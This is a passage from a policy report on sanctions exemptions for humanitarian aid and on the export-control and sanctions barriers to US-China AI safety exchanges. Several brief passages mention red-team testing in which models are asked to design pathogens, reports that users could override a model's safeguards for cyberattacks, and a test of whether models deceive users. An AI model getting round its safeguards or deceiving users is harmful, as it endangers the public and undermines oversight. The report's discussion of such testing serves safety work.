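- In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, aid groups could support health services in areas held by M23, an armed group under UN sanctions.
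- In Yemen and north-west Syria, aid groups could pay utility taxes and their staff's income tax without fear of breaching sanctions, according to the Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023).

The Secretary-General's report of September 2023, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2664 (2022)*, is broader but contains no survey. UN officials compiled it from their own records, consultations with sanctions experts and aid agencies, and academic research. According to the report, the Somalia exemption of 2010 prompted talks between authorities, banks and aid groups, after which banks released, within days, payments they had held for weeks. This is compatible with the slow change in behaviour that one aid organization described to Debarre, since a bank can release one payment quickly and still take years to change its usual practice.

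The most recent survey, which the Charity & Security Network conducted in November and December 2025, is less encouraging. It covered 20 nonprofits, nearly all American, and a separate group of 11 funders and financial firms, including four banks. The network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force Regarding United States* reports that 15 of the 20 nonprofits had experienced delayed or rejected wire transfers since 2016, and seven had lost accounts or had assets frozen. Three nonprofits said access had improved because of the US licenses of December 2022 and the guidance that followed, seven had noticed no change, and ten were unsure.

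The sample is small, and the network was trying to persuade the task force to lower the US rating. The wire transfer question also covers almost seven years before the exemption, so the answers cannot show whether delays have become rarer. But only three respondents used the opportunity to praise the licenses, which the network itself admires.

### Why a bank refuses a lawful payment

Suppose the NGO that supports the Somali clinic asks its bank to send $10,200 to its local account. The bank will earn $40. It might refuse for these reasons:

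1. The bank's software flags the payment because of its destination, and a compliance officer has to review it.
2. The officer must decide whether the exemption applies. That means checking the NGO's status, the purpose of the money and the sanctions of every country involved, which may have different exemptions.
3. A mistake could be expensive. The bank might face a fine, bad publicity or criticism from the examiners who inspect it.
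4. If the payment is in dollars, it will probably pass through a correspondent bank in New York. That bank repeats the checks, although it knows less about the charity.
5. Refusal costs the bank only $40 and perhaps a small customer.

With invented figures, the bank's calculation might look like this:

| Payment | Fee | Cost of checks | Expected penalty | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
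| Ordinary payment to a German supplier | $40 | $5 | $0 | $35 gain |
| Aid payment without an exemption | $40 | $100 | $100 (a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million) | $160 loss |
| Aid payment with an exemption | $40 | $100 | $10 (a 1 in 1,000,000 chance) | $70 loss |
| Aid payment with an exemption and quick checks | $40 | $20 | $10 | $10 gain |

In this example the exemption removes nine-tenths of the legal risk, but the bank still loses money on the payment. It makes money only if the checks also become cheaper.

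Experts disagree about how much profit drives de-risking. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason. The Stimson Center's *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664* also argues that banks put profit first and have little incentive to work in high-risk areas. The Charity & Security Network disagrees, because only one of the 20 nonprofits in its study had heard this reason from a bank or payment company. Of the 11 funders and financial firms in the study, two named profitability as a challenge, while seven named compliance costs and six named regulatory penalties. These answers are compatible with the Treasury's view, since compliance costs and penalties are what make a charity's account unprofitable.

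Bankers put much of the blame on supervisors. The Norwegian Refugee Council convened experts from 15 international financial institutions in 2024 and published their recommendations in June 2025. According to Jaeger's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels*, the group found that bank supervisors know little about humanitarian exemptions and tolerate no risk. Jaeger does not say how many members held this view. In the US survey, seven of the 11 funders and financial firms thought that supervisors expected too much and treated most nonprofits as inherently high-risk.

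The exemption leaves in place the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, which can lead a bank to refuse a payment that the exemption allows. The Global NPO Coalition, which represents nonprofits in discussions of these rules, considers them a major cause of de-risking.

A university or conference has similar reasons to refuse a lawful AI safety exchange. It may gain little from one foreign co-author and fear a large penalty, so it may ban more than the law requires, as NeurIPS did in March 2026.

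### What governments and banks have tried

Governments have mostly relied on written guidance. Six UN sanctions committees had issued notices on the exemption by November 2024, but the committee for ISIL and Al-Qaida had not. OFAC published guidance on the US licenses in February 2023 but warned that it lacked the force of law, so the Charity & Security Network argued that it would do little to reassure banks. Two years later, Jaeger reported that some regulators, local banks and charities still did not know that the exemptions existed. In the US survey, eight of the 11 funders and financial firms said that US agencies rarely gave them clear guidance on nonprofit clients.

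Even clear guidance may not change what examiners do. US regulators revised their examination manual in 2021 to say that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving charities. One respondent to the 2025 survey complained that examiners still questioned where a charity's money came from, even though most of it came from the US government.

Direct contact may work better, as it did with the compliance chief in Yemen. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States have working groups in which officials, banks and aid groups discuss such problems. Jaeger's experts called these groups "very effective" but gave no figures on payments. The groups have not solved the problem. Jaeger also cites a submission in which the Global NPO Coalition reported that 32 percent of payments to Syria in 2023 arrived between three and ten months late, but does not give the sample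 behind that figure.

Debarre suggests "letters of comfort", in which a government promises not to pursue banks for agreed activities and to reduce the penalties for accidental breaches. No government is known to have issued such letters for payments under Resolution 2664, so banks' response is still unknown. In the example above, a perfect guarantee would remove the $10 expected penalty, but the bank would still lose $60 because of the checks. Debarre also proposes financial incentives, which could cover that loss.

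Dedicated payment channels have had mixed results. In Afghanistan, the December 2021 exemption let aid groups bring in limited funds, but they still needed a separate UN cash facility. North Korea still had no banking channel for aid in 2023, and aid groups carried in cash, at some risk. The UN Security Council generally bans correspondent banking with North Korea, and the standing humanitarian exemption doesn't lift that ban.

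### India's objection and the evidence on diversion

India abstained in 2022 partly because it feared that listed groups would pose as charities, as Kamboj said some in her region had already done. A front organization could collect money for flood victims and pass it to fighters. If banks come to trust payments marked as humanitarian, they may be less likely to notice the diversion.

Supporters of the exemption reply that it does not protect sham charities. Debarre distinguishes diversion, such as the theft of aid, from incidental benefits, such as an unavoidable road toll. The resolution permits paying the toll, but a front does not qualify as an aid organization. However, the exemption also covers implementing partners, so a front could pose as a local partner of a genuine NGO. The NGO must then detect the deception through its own checks.

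Supporters also cite the exemption's record. Drawing on aid organizations, governments and UN sanctions experts, Debarre found that nobody had reported such diversion by November 2024. Those sources had not seen a significant increase in incidental benefits either. At the institute's 2023 meeting, one participant said there was no evidence of "systemic" diversion, a narrower claim because it allows for isolated cases.

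The Emergency Relief Coordinator's briefings were more cautious. On 7 November 2024, OCHA staff told the Sudan committee that they had received no reports of payments to listed parties, or of diversion known to benefit them. But the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* (2024) adds that OCHA "did not rule out" indirect benefits to those parties from diversion that had already occurred. OCHA gave the same assurance and caveat for the Central African Republic two weeks later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Pursuant to Resolution 2745 (2024) Receives Briefing* (2024).

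OCHA depends heavily on what aid groups tell it, and they have reasons to stay silent. An NGO that admits to losing food to an armed group may lose its donors or endanger its staff. The guide *UN Security Council Resolution 2664* (February 2025), from the NGO network ICVA, advises members on contributing to the briefings and covers the potential risks to them. A front organization would not report itself, so the briefings are weakest on the danger that India described.

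Other observers had more freedom to report abuse. According to the Global Observatory, the Council had asked the UN team that monitors the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions to collect information on possible diversion. Governments that disliked the exemption also had intelligence services and a motive to publish a damaging case before the December 2024 vote. None did, so large-scale abuse in the first two years is unlikely, but small or well-hidden losses could have gone unnoticed.

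There is also no baseline for comparison, because before 2022 aid groups followed what participants in the 2023 meeting called a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to benefits for listed parties. If reports of diversion rise, the cause may be greater openness rather than more theft. There appears to be no later public finding that the exemption caused diversion, but little new evidence has come out since 2024.

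An exemption for AI safety exchanges would have a similar weakness if the laboratories using it were also the main source of reports on leaked capabilities. Independent inspectors would give sceptical governments better evidence.

### The cost of proof

The resolution asks aid groups only for "reasonable efforts", but donors can demand more. Some aid groups told the 2023 meeting that donors had demanded more reporting after the resolution because they feared it would make diversion more likely. Others said donors had relaxed their terms. Debarre reports, for example, that some development donors no longer required aid groups to check the final recipients of aid against sanctions lists.

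The checks take money from aid. One respondent to the 2025 survey spent about $100,000 a year on the paperwork for rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and nine of the 20 nonprofits had increased spending on compliance and lawyers because of financial restrictions. Some donors also require a dedicated risk-management team in areas where diversion is likely. A $100,000 cost is 0.2 percent of a $50 million budget but 10 percent of a $1 million one. Only about two of the nonprofits surveyed had budgets of $1 million or less, so the survey may understate the burden on small groups.

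Local groups have the most difficulty when they work outside the UN's plans, appeals and clusters. A larger partner may bring them under the exemption, but it may also require them to follow its donors' reporting rules. Participants in the 2023 meeting suggested a common reporting template and shared risk-management units, which would spread the cost. The template could also make banks' checks cheaper.

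Banks may distrust some charities for reasons unrelated to their paperwork. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* describes a study of Muslim-led charities in Britain. Of those that responded, 68 percent had difficulty opening bank accounts and 42 percent had lost banking services completely. Charities with banking problems may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high. One charity said men had come to its field offices and demanded payment at gunpoint. The exemption does little to help a charity send money abroad if it cannot open an account.

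### Aid cuts and conflict since 2025

The exemption can make a payment lawful, but it cannot fund the payment or protect the people delivering aid. In October 2025, a senior OCHA official appealed to the Security Council for money for Syria (Rajasingham 2025, *As Syrians deal with critical aid cuts, OCHA appeals*). At least 326 aid workers died in attacks and other violence across 21 countries that year, according to *Statement to the Security Council by Tom Fletcher*. If a clinic closes because its grant has ended or its road is under fire, the closure is not evidence of whether the exemption works.

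US politics also makes the 2025 survey harder to interpret. In September 2025, the Trump administration took executive action against what it called domestic terrorism, and many nonprofits saw the action as an attack on them. A month later, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, one of the world's largest foundations, paused its grants to US nonprofits, citing uncertainty about US policy. The survey began soon afterward. Six of the 11 funders and financial firms called the environment for funding and banking nonprofits increasingly restrictive, and some blamed the politicization of regulators. Their answers may reflect fear of the US government more than any weakness in the sanctions licenses.

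To isolate the exemption's effect, researchers could compare similar payments by the same organizations to the same countries before and after December 2022, and record why banks delayed or refused them. The Norwegian Refugee Council's figures come closest to such a comparison. Those figures worsened again in 2023, so the aid cuts and US politics of 2025 cannot explain the change.

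## Which laws interrupt AI safety exchanges

Aid groups struggle mostly with asset freezes and with banks that refuse lawful payments. AI safety exchanges between the United States and China face more kinds of obstacles, because they involve software, unpublished research and travel as well as money. OFAC administers only some of the relevant rules, and organizers sometimes exclude people when no rule requires it.

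### The exchanges and their legal form

The US and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around the time US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned dialogue as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since President Trump returned to office. China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The AI dialogue may therefore stop if the trade talks break down.

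Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the dialogue at their Washington summit days later and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. In separate statements, the White House promised another exchange "by November" on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China promised one "in November" on AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

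The dialogue and the channel therefore rest on political understandings, which either government can abandon without repealing a law or leaving a treaty. The understandings also do not exempt participants from export controls. A company engineer who joins the talks still needs a license to disclose controlled information, unless an existing exception applies.

The incident channel remains vague. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that two days before the leaders met again, the governments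 had not said publicly who would staff the channel.

A channel also needs someone to answer it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. They add that companies, which are likely to notice most failures first, have no role in the proposed system.

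Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

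A week before the Shenzhen talks, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, correctly predicted that the dialogue would survive but that Washington would tighten its export controls. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models on rented chips could lose access to them while the two governments are still discussing how to test models.

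Private dialogues have even less legal form, since they depend on an invitation and a funder. In August 2026, Chinese officials and researchers met in Beijing with an American group that included the Asia Society, a New York nonprofit. The meeting was part of a series that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes the series as "Track 1.5" because it mixes officials with private participants. Conferences have written rules, which their organizers set within the law of the country where they are based.

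### Which rules apply to which exchange

Neither country generally forbids its researchers from discussing AI safety with the other's researchers. The legal risk grows when they share unpublished results, and grows further when they provide access to a model.

| Exchange | What can stop it | What is usually already lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue and incident channel | Either government's decision to stay away | Talks between officials |
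| Private dialogues | Visa refusals; OFAC's listing of a participant; export controls on unpublished technical detail | Conversation and published work |
| Conferences and peer review | Visa refusals; OFAC's listing of an author's employer; over-compliance by organizers | Reading and citing published papers |
| Joint research | The Entity List; export controls; bans on public funding | Basic research that the partners intend to publish |
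| Joint tests of unreleased models | Export controls in both countries; OFAC's listing of either partner | Very little, if the tests produce sensitive results |

OFAC could do the most damage to an individual partnership. If it put a Chinese laboratory on the SDN List, Americans could no longer pay the laboratory or provide services to it. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to be on that list.

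Even then, IEEPA would leave some contact lawful. Congress exempted informational materials, personal communication that transfers nothing of value, and ordinary travel transactions. An American could still telephone a scientist at the listed laboratory or read its papers. But OFAC's rules on Iran, for example, do not exempt material that does not yet exist, so a finished paper has more protection than a joint draft. Congress also did not exempt information that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons.

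Since 2011, annual US spending laws have also barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from working bilaterally with China unless a law authorizes the work. Either agency can avoid the ban by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The White House office advises the president on AI, so its staff might need this certification before joining a safety project with Chinese officials. The ban does not stop a university from doing the same project with private money.

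Visa rules can stop an exchange that every other rule allows. In May 2020 Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. His proclamation covers student and exchange visas, so it could keep a doctoral student out of an American safety laboratory for years without affecting a professor's three-day business trip. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas took so long (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

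### Chinese AI institutions on US lists

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled goods, software or technology without a license. It forbids different things from the SDN List. An American may pay a listed organization, meet its staff and discuss published research with them, but needs a license to send them unpublished technical material that falls under the export rules.

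The US Entity List restricts two Chinese organizations that had been among the most willing to discuss AI safety with foreigners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, was added in March 2025. A year earlier, it had co-hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed limits on dangerous AI. Zhipu, a developer that signed a set of international safety commitments in May 2024, was added in January 2025.

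Suppose an American safety group wants to work with BAAI on a test of whether models deceive their users. The group can present its published method at a conference in Beijing, answer questions about it, and send BAAI software that anyone can already download. It will probably need a license to send an unpublished version of the software, even if no one could use it to cause harm. The Commerce Department often presumes that it will refuse licenses for exports to listed Chinese organizations.

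More potential partners could face the same restriction. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. The accusation did not put any of the companies on a list, but if the Commerce Department listed them because of it, American laboratories would need licenses to send unpublished safety tools to the developers of some of China's most capable models.

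### How a safety test produces controlled information

A joint test can need a license even when both partners have lawful access to the model. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, testers looking for biological risks ask the model to design a pathogen and draft the laboratory instructions for making it, hold long conversations with it about weapons, and record how easily a user can get around its safeguards. A model trained only on public documents may still combine them into instructions that nobody has published. The prompts, the answers and the final report can then all contain controlled information.

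Two US agencies control this information. The Commerce Department covers technology with civilian and military uses, such as unpublished methods for producing Nipah virus or the poison ricin. The State Department covers military technology, which could include advice on turning anthrax into a weapon. Both treat showing such information to a foreign colleague in the same US office as an export to that colleague's country.

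The restrictions depend heavily on the colleague's nationality. The Commerce Department lets some biological technology go without a license to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Britain is a member, but China and Russia are not. A British tester could therefore see some of the results at once, while a Chinese tester would have to wait for a license. For military information, both would need approval from the State Department, which normally refuses applications for China.

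Both agencies exclude published information from their controls, and Commerce also excludes fundamental research, but confidential test results seldom qualify. A laboratory could publish the results to make sharing them lawful, but that would also give them to anyone who wanted to build a weapon, so the exclusions are least useful for the most dangerous findings.

The Commerce Department also forbids Americans to provide services that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test should not count as such a service, but they want the department to confirm this because researchers could otherwise fear prosecution for running one.

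Cyber tests raise a similar problem. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found security flaws that human researchers had missed for decades. A report on such a flaw helps defenders fix it but also helps attackers exploit it. The US Commerce Department controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, with exceptions for certain defensive work. Sending a working example that proves a model can break into computers may therefore require a license, even if a warning alone would not.

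### The Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5, which the company had released to the public days earlier. The order also covered the more specialized Mythos 5. HSF Kramer calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

The order, as quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped create the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to keep using Fable 5.

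Commerce used its export control powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It often exercises them by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular product. Unlike a change to the general regulations, a letter can take effect without being published in the Federal Register. Congress also exempted decisions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual route for challenging an agency in court.

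The reason for the order is disputed. HSF Kramer says Commerce cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Froman mentions two other explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was escalating an older dispute over military use of the company's models.

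Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Ten days before the order, Trump had created a voluntary system for the government to review new models and said it imposed no licensing requirement. Neither Anthropic's cooperation nor the voluntary system protected the company or its users. Any laboratory that relies on informal assurances about a safety exchange takes the same risk.

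The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce allowed a small group of vetted users back to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, but the government ended the controls within a week of the first reports of the case, so an early court ruling had little chance to affect the outcome.

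The 12 June order had no known exception for safety testers. A foreign specialist studying how users defeat Fable's safeguards that morning would have lost access by the evening. Commerce acted faster than OFAC did against Iran in August, when researchers had about two weeks to wind down their exchanges.

### China's draft controls

China can also restrict an exchange. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and large computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

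If the draft becomes law, a Chinese developer could let American testers in California send questions to a model running in Hangzhou, but might need a license to install the same model on the testers' own computers. Testers can find out remotely whether a model will answer a dangerous request, but they need a copy to study how it works inside.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

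An American exemption could not remove these requirements. If both partners in a joint test send each other unpublished material, each government has to permit what its own side sends, and the stricter government's rules limit the test for both partners.

### NeurIPS and the wrong list

The March 2026 dispute over the NeurIPS conference involved a legal prohibition, a mistake about its scope, and a Chinese response that continued after the mistake was corrected. On 23 March, the San Diego-based NeurIPS Foundation published a conference handbook that, for the first time, explicitly tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation said it could not provide services such as peer review to people representing sanctioned institutions.

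The foundation's legal duty covered only organizations on the SDN List, but the handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which also returns names from lists with much lighter restrictions. The Wire China reports that the results included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Both are on a list of companies that the US government connects to China's military. OFAC forbids Americans to trade in these companies' shares, but it does not forbid anyone to review their papers. An editor who searched for "Megvii" would have found a match and rejected a paper that the conference could lawfully accept.

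A computer-generated summary attached to Caixin's article also put Megvii, Huawei and SenseTime on the wrong list, the SDN List. If they had been on it, the law would have required the ban on their papers.

The reaction came quickly because Chinese researchers are important to the conference. By 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit or review papers. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) joined the boycott, and the Chinese bodies withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. Some researchers elsewhere also joined. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced she would not review papers that year.

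On 27 March NeurIPS apologized, replaced the link with one to the correct list and clarified its policy. The ban had lasted four days and stopped no papers, since the submission deadline was in May. But CAST still disregarded NeurIPS papers when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared their employers would consider it "politically incorrect". CAST and other bodies also asked the organizers of Chinese conferences how their events could compete better with foreign ones.

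An exemption from the SDN restrictions would have made the foundation's lawyers less nervous, but it would not have corrected a link to the wrong list, and no American rule could make CAST count NeurIPS papers again. Clear official guidance, published before the handbook, might have helped more. OFAC settled a similar question in 2004, when it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under US embargo, according to The Transmitter. Roudi suggested that NeurIPS should at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

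The dispute worsened an existing decline in US-Chinese collaboration on AI. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that this collaboration had peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that American researchers now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. US export controls do not prohibit a talk that contains only published work.

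## Existing exemptions for technical safety and standards work

Governments already let rivals cooperate on some technical subjects, such as mobile networks, nuclear safety and air navigation. These permissions are closer to an AI safety exemption than exemptions for food aid are, because they allow people to share knowledge that a rival might also use to become stronger.

### How the US standards rule grew

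In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List. American and Huawei engineers took part in the same international bodies that write technical standards, such as those for 5G mobile networks. After the listing, an American who explained an unpublished design at a meeting might need a license.

The US Commerce Department issued a temporary license for 5G standards work within a week of listing Huawei, and extended it until August 2020. Before it expired, the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced it with a rule that had no end date. That rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), let Americans share some technology with Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates to help write or revise a standard in a "standards organization". The bureau defined this as a voluntary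 body that works by consensus. It wanted these bodies to give American proposals full consideration.

The 2020 rule was too narrow to reassure American companies. It did not cover software, and it applied only to Huawei, although other listed organizations attended the same meetings. Standards bodies often do not know which company a participant works for, so an American speaker could not easily check whether anyone in the audience worked for a listed organization. Companies stopped sharing information, and some standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

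In September 2022 the bureau extended the permission to most of the Entity List and added some software and encryption technology. It also made the permission depend on whether the work was a "standards-related activity" instead of whether the body was a standards organization. But it left out organizations restricted under certain other provisions, including more than 400 it had listed since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organization might attend.

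In July 2024, during the third year of the war in Ukraine, the bureau placed qualifying standards work outside its export regulations. This widened the permission to include recipients in Russia, and it no longer matters whether a recipient is on the Entity List or is a military user. The bureau gave the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets air safety standards, where American and Russian regulators both take part.

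The bureau justified the change as serving the national interest. It cited the U.S. Code, in which Congress tied national security to American leadership in science and technology. If Americans withdrew from standards bodies, other countries would write the standards, and American companies would have to redesign their products to comply. The bureau concluded that this danger "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology.

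### What the standards rule would allow for AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security last widened the rule in October 2024, to cover some spacecraft technology, and the rule was still in force in August 2026. Standards work must meet three conditions:

- People must share the software or technology in order to develop, revise, interpret or apply a written standard. This includes checking whether a product meets it.
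- The software or technology must be absent from the Commerce Control List, be on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belong to certain categories of encryption and spacecraft technology.
- The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

The American safety group that wanted to send the Beijing institute BAAI an unpublished test for deceptive models would probably need a license if the project were private. The group could send the test without a license if the two were developing it into a public standard and its software was not on the control list. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for open-source developers, suggests using meeting minutes as evidence that participants intended to publish.

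The rule may even protect some confidential testing. One commenter described "plugfests", where competitors privately test unreleased products against each other to find out why they don't work together. The Linux Foundation thinks the bureau accepted that plugfests qualify. By analogy, an American and a Chinese laboratory could privately check their unreleased models against a published safety standard, as long as they exchanged only permitted technology.

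Warnings about security flaws are less clearly exempt than standards work. Commenters told the bureau that restrictions kept them from getting urgent information about cyber incidents, and that large companies on the Entity List might not disclose the flaws they discovered. The Linux Foundation reads the bureau's reply as covering disclosures connected to a standard. A laboratory could not safely rely on that reading to warn a rival about a dangerous model if no standard was involved.

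The rule doesn't cover the most sensitive material, such as test results that explain how to produce Nipah virus, or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that fall in the control list's category for weights. The State Department's controls and OFAC's sanctions also still apply.

The standards rule is more secure than an ordinary exception to the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend any such exception without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, according to its *License Exceptions*. The standards rule excludes qualifying work from the regulations, so the bureau would have to amend them before it could use them to restrict that work. A letter like the one that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models should therefore not apply to that work.

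Because the exclusion does not depend on the recipient, it also continues to apply when organizations are added to the Entity List. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. Neither decision affected standards work that met the three conditions. But the bureau could repeal the exclusion on the day it publishes a new rule, without inviting comments beforehand, just as it put the 2020 and 2024 rules into effect.

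### Nuclear safety, space and emergencies in the EU's Russia sanctions

The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned exports to Russia of all dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The ban also covers related advice and training. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022), which imposed the ban, let national authorities approve exports case by case for purposes including the safety of civil nuclear plants, nuclear research, space programmes run jointly by governments, maritime safety, and cooperation with the Russian government in "purely civilian matters".

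The EU explained only that it wanted limited exemptions for "legitimate and pre-determined purposes". It probably also had practical reasons, since several EU countries run Soviet-designed reactors and European astronauts share the International Space Station with Russians. When the EU later defined Russia's energy sector, which faces further restrictions, it excluded civil nuclear work, citing Paks II, a Russian-designed nuclear project in Hungary, as an example.

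The space permission was badly drafted at first. The EU let authorities approve exports for joint space programmes but also told them to refuse anything that seemed intended for the space industry. An official could have used that instruction to refuse nearly everything the permission allowed. By February 2024 the EU had exempted joint space programmes from the instruction, according to the amended text of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 833/2014* (2014).

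The nuclear and space permissions were still in the regulation two years after the invasion. This is only modest evidence of resilience, because an authority can refuse every application, or suspend or revoke existing approvals, without changing the text.

Another of the EU's standing exemptions covers the "urgent prevention or mitigation" of an event likely to cause serious harm to human health, safety or the environment. Exporters can use it only for civilian recipients and must notify their national authority within 30 days of their first export. It was still in force in February 2024. If a European laboratory found a fault that could make a Russian hospital's AI system harm patients, the laboratory could cite this exemption to send a fix.

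However, the EU exempted such exports only from the sanctions. An exporter of dual-use software must still follow the EU's ordinary export controls, which may require a license, so the laboratory could have to wait for approval despite the emergency.

The EU withdrew another standing exemption close to AI safety. In February 2022 it let exporters supply goods and technology for the cyber-security of people and organizations in Russia, except the government and bodies it controls. By February 2024 exporters needed an authority's approval to do this. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) further restricted security services for Russian organizations in April 2026.

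The same regulation bans universities and research bodies in the EU from accepting Russian public money. The EU argued that joint research can transfer knowledge to Russia and be used in influence campaigns. So a European university could not accept Russian state funding for an AI safety project, even if the research itself needed no permission.

### Aviation safety in Russia and Iran

Aircraft makers normally have a continuing duty to help operators keep their planes safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the export of aviation technology to Russia and the provision of related technical help. EASA's *Common Issues*, a set of answers from the EU's aviation safety agency, confirms that the sanctions override the manufacturers' duty to Russian operators.

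EBAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a guide from a European business aviation association, told manufacturers that the EU's ban on technical help stopped them from sending Russian customers technical information, even about safety, unless it was already public. A manufacturer could receive a Russian operator's report of an incident involving its product, but it could not reply with unpublished repair instructions.

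In July 2022 the EU added a standing exemption for exchanging information to set technical standards at ICAO. The *Table Summary of Sanctions IX Maintenance and Alignment Package* (2022), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, lists it among that month's changes. The EU wanted to "safeguard the technical industrial standard setting work" of the organization, as quoted in ch-aviation's *EU clarifies Russia sanctions on aircraft spares and tech*. The exemption let Russian and European engineers discuss standards for all aircraft, but a European manufacturer still could not send a Russian airline an unpublished repair manual.

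OFAC's policy of licensing aircraft safety work in Iran case by case did not survive the US pressure campaign of 2026.

### Which permissions survived

| Permission | Type | Who may use it | Rules it relaxes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US standards work | Standing | Anyone who meets the three conditions | Commerce's export regulations | Widened in 2022 and 2024; in force in August 2026 |
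| EU nuclear safety and space | Case by case | Exporters with civilian recipients | EU trade sanctions on Russia | Still in the text in February 2024 |
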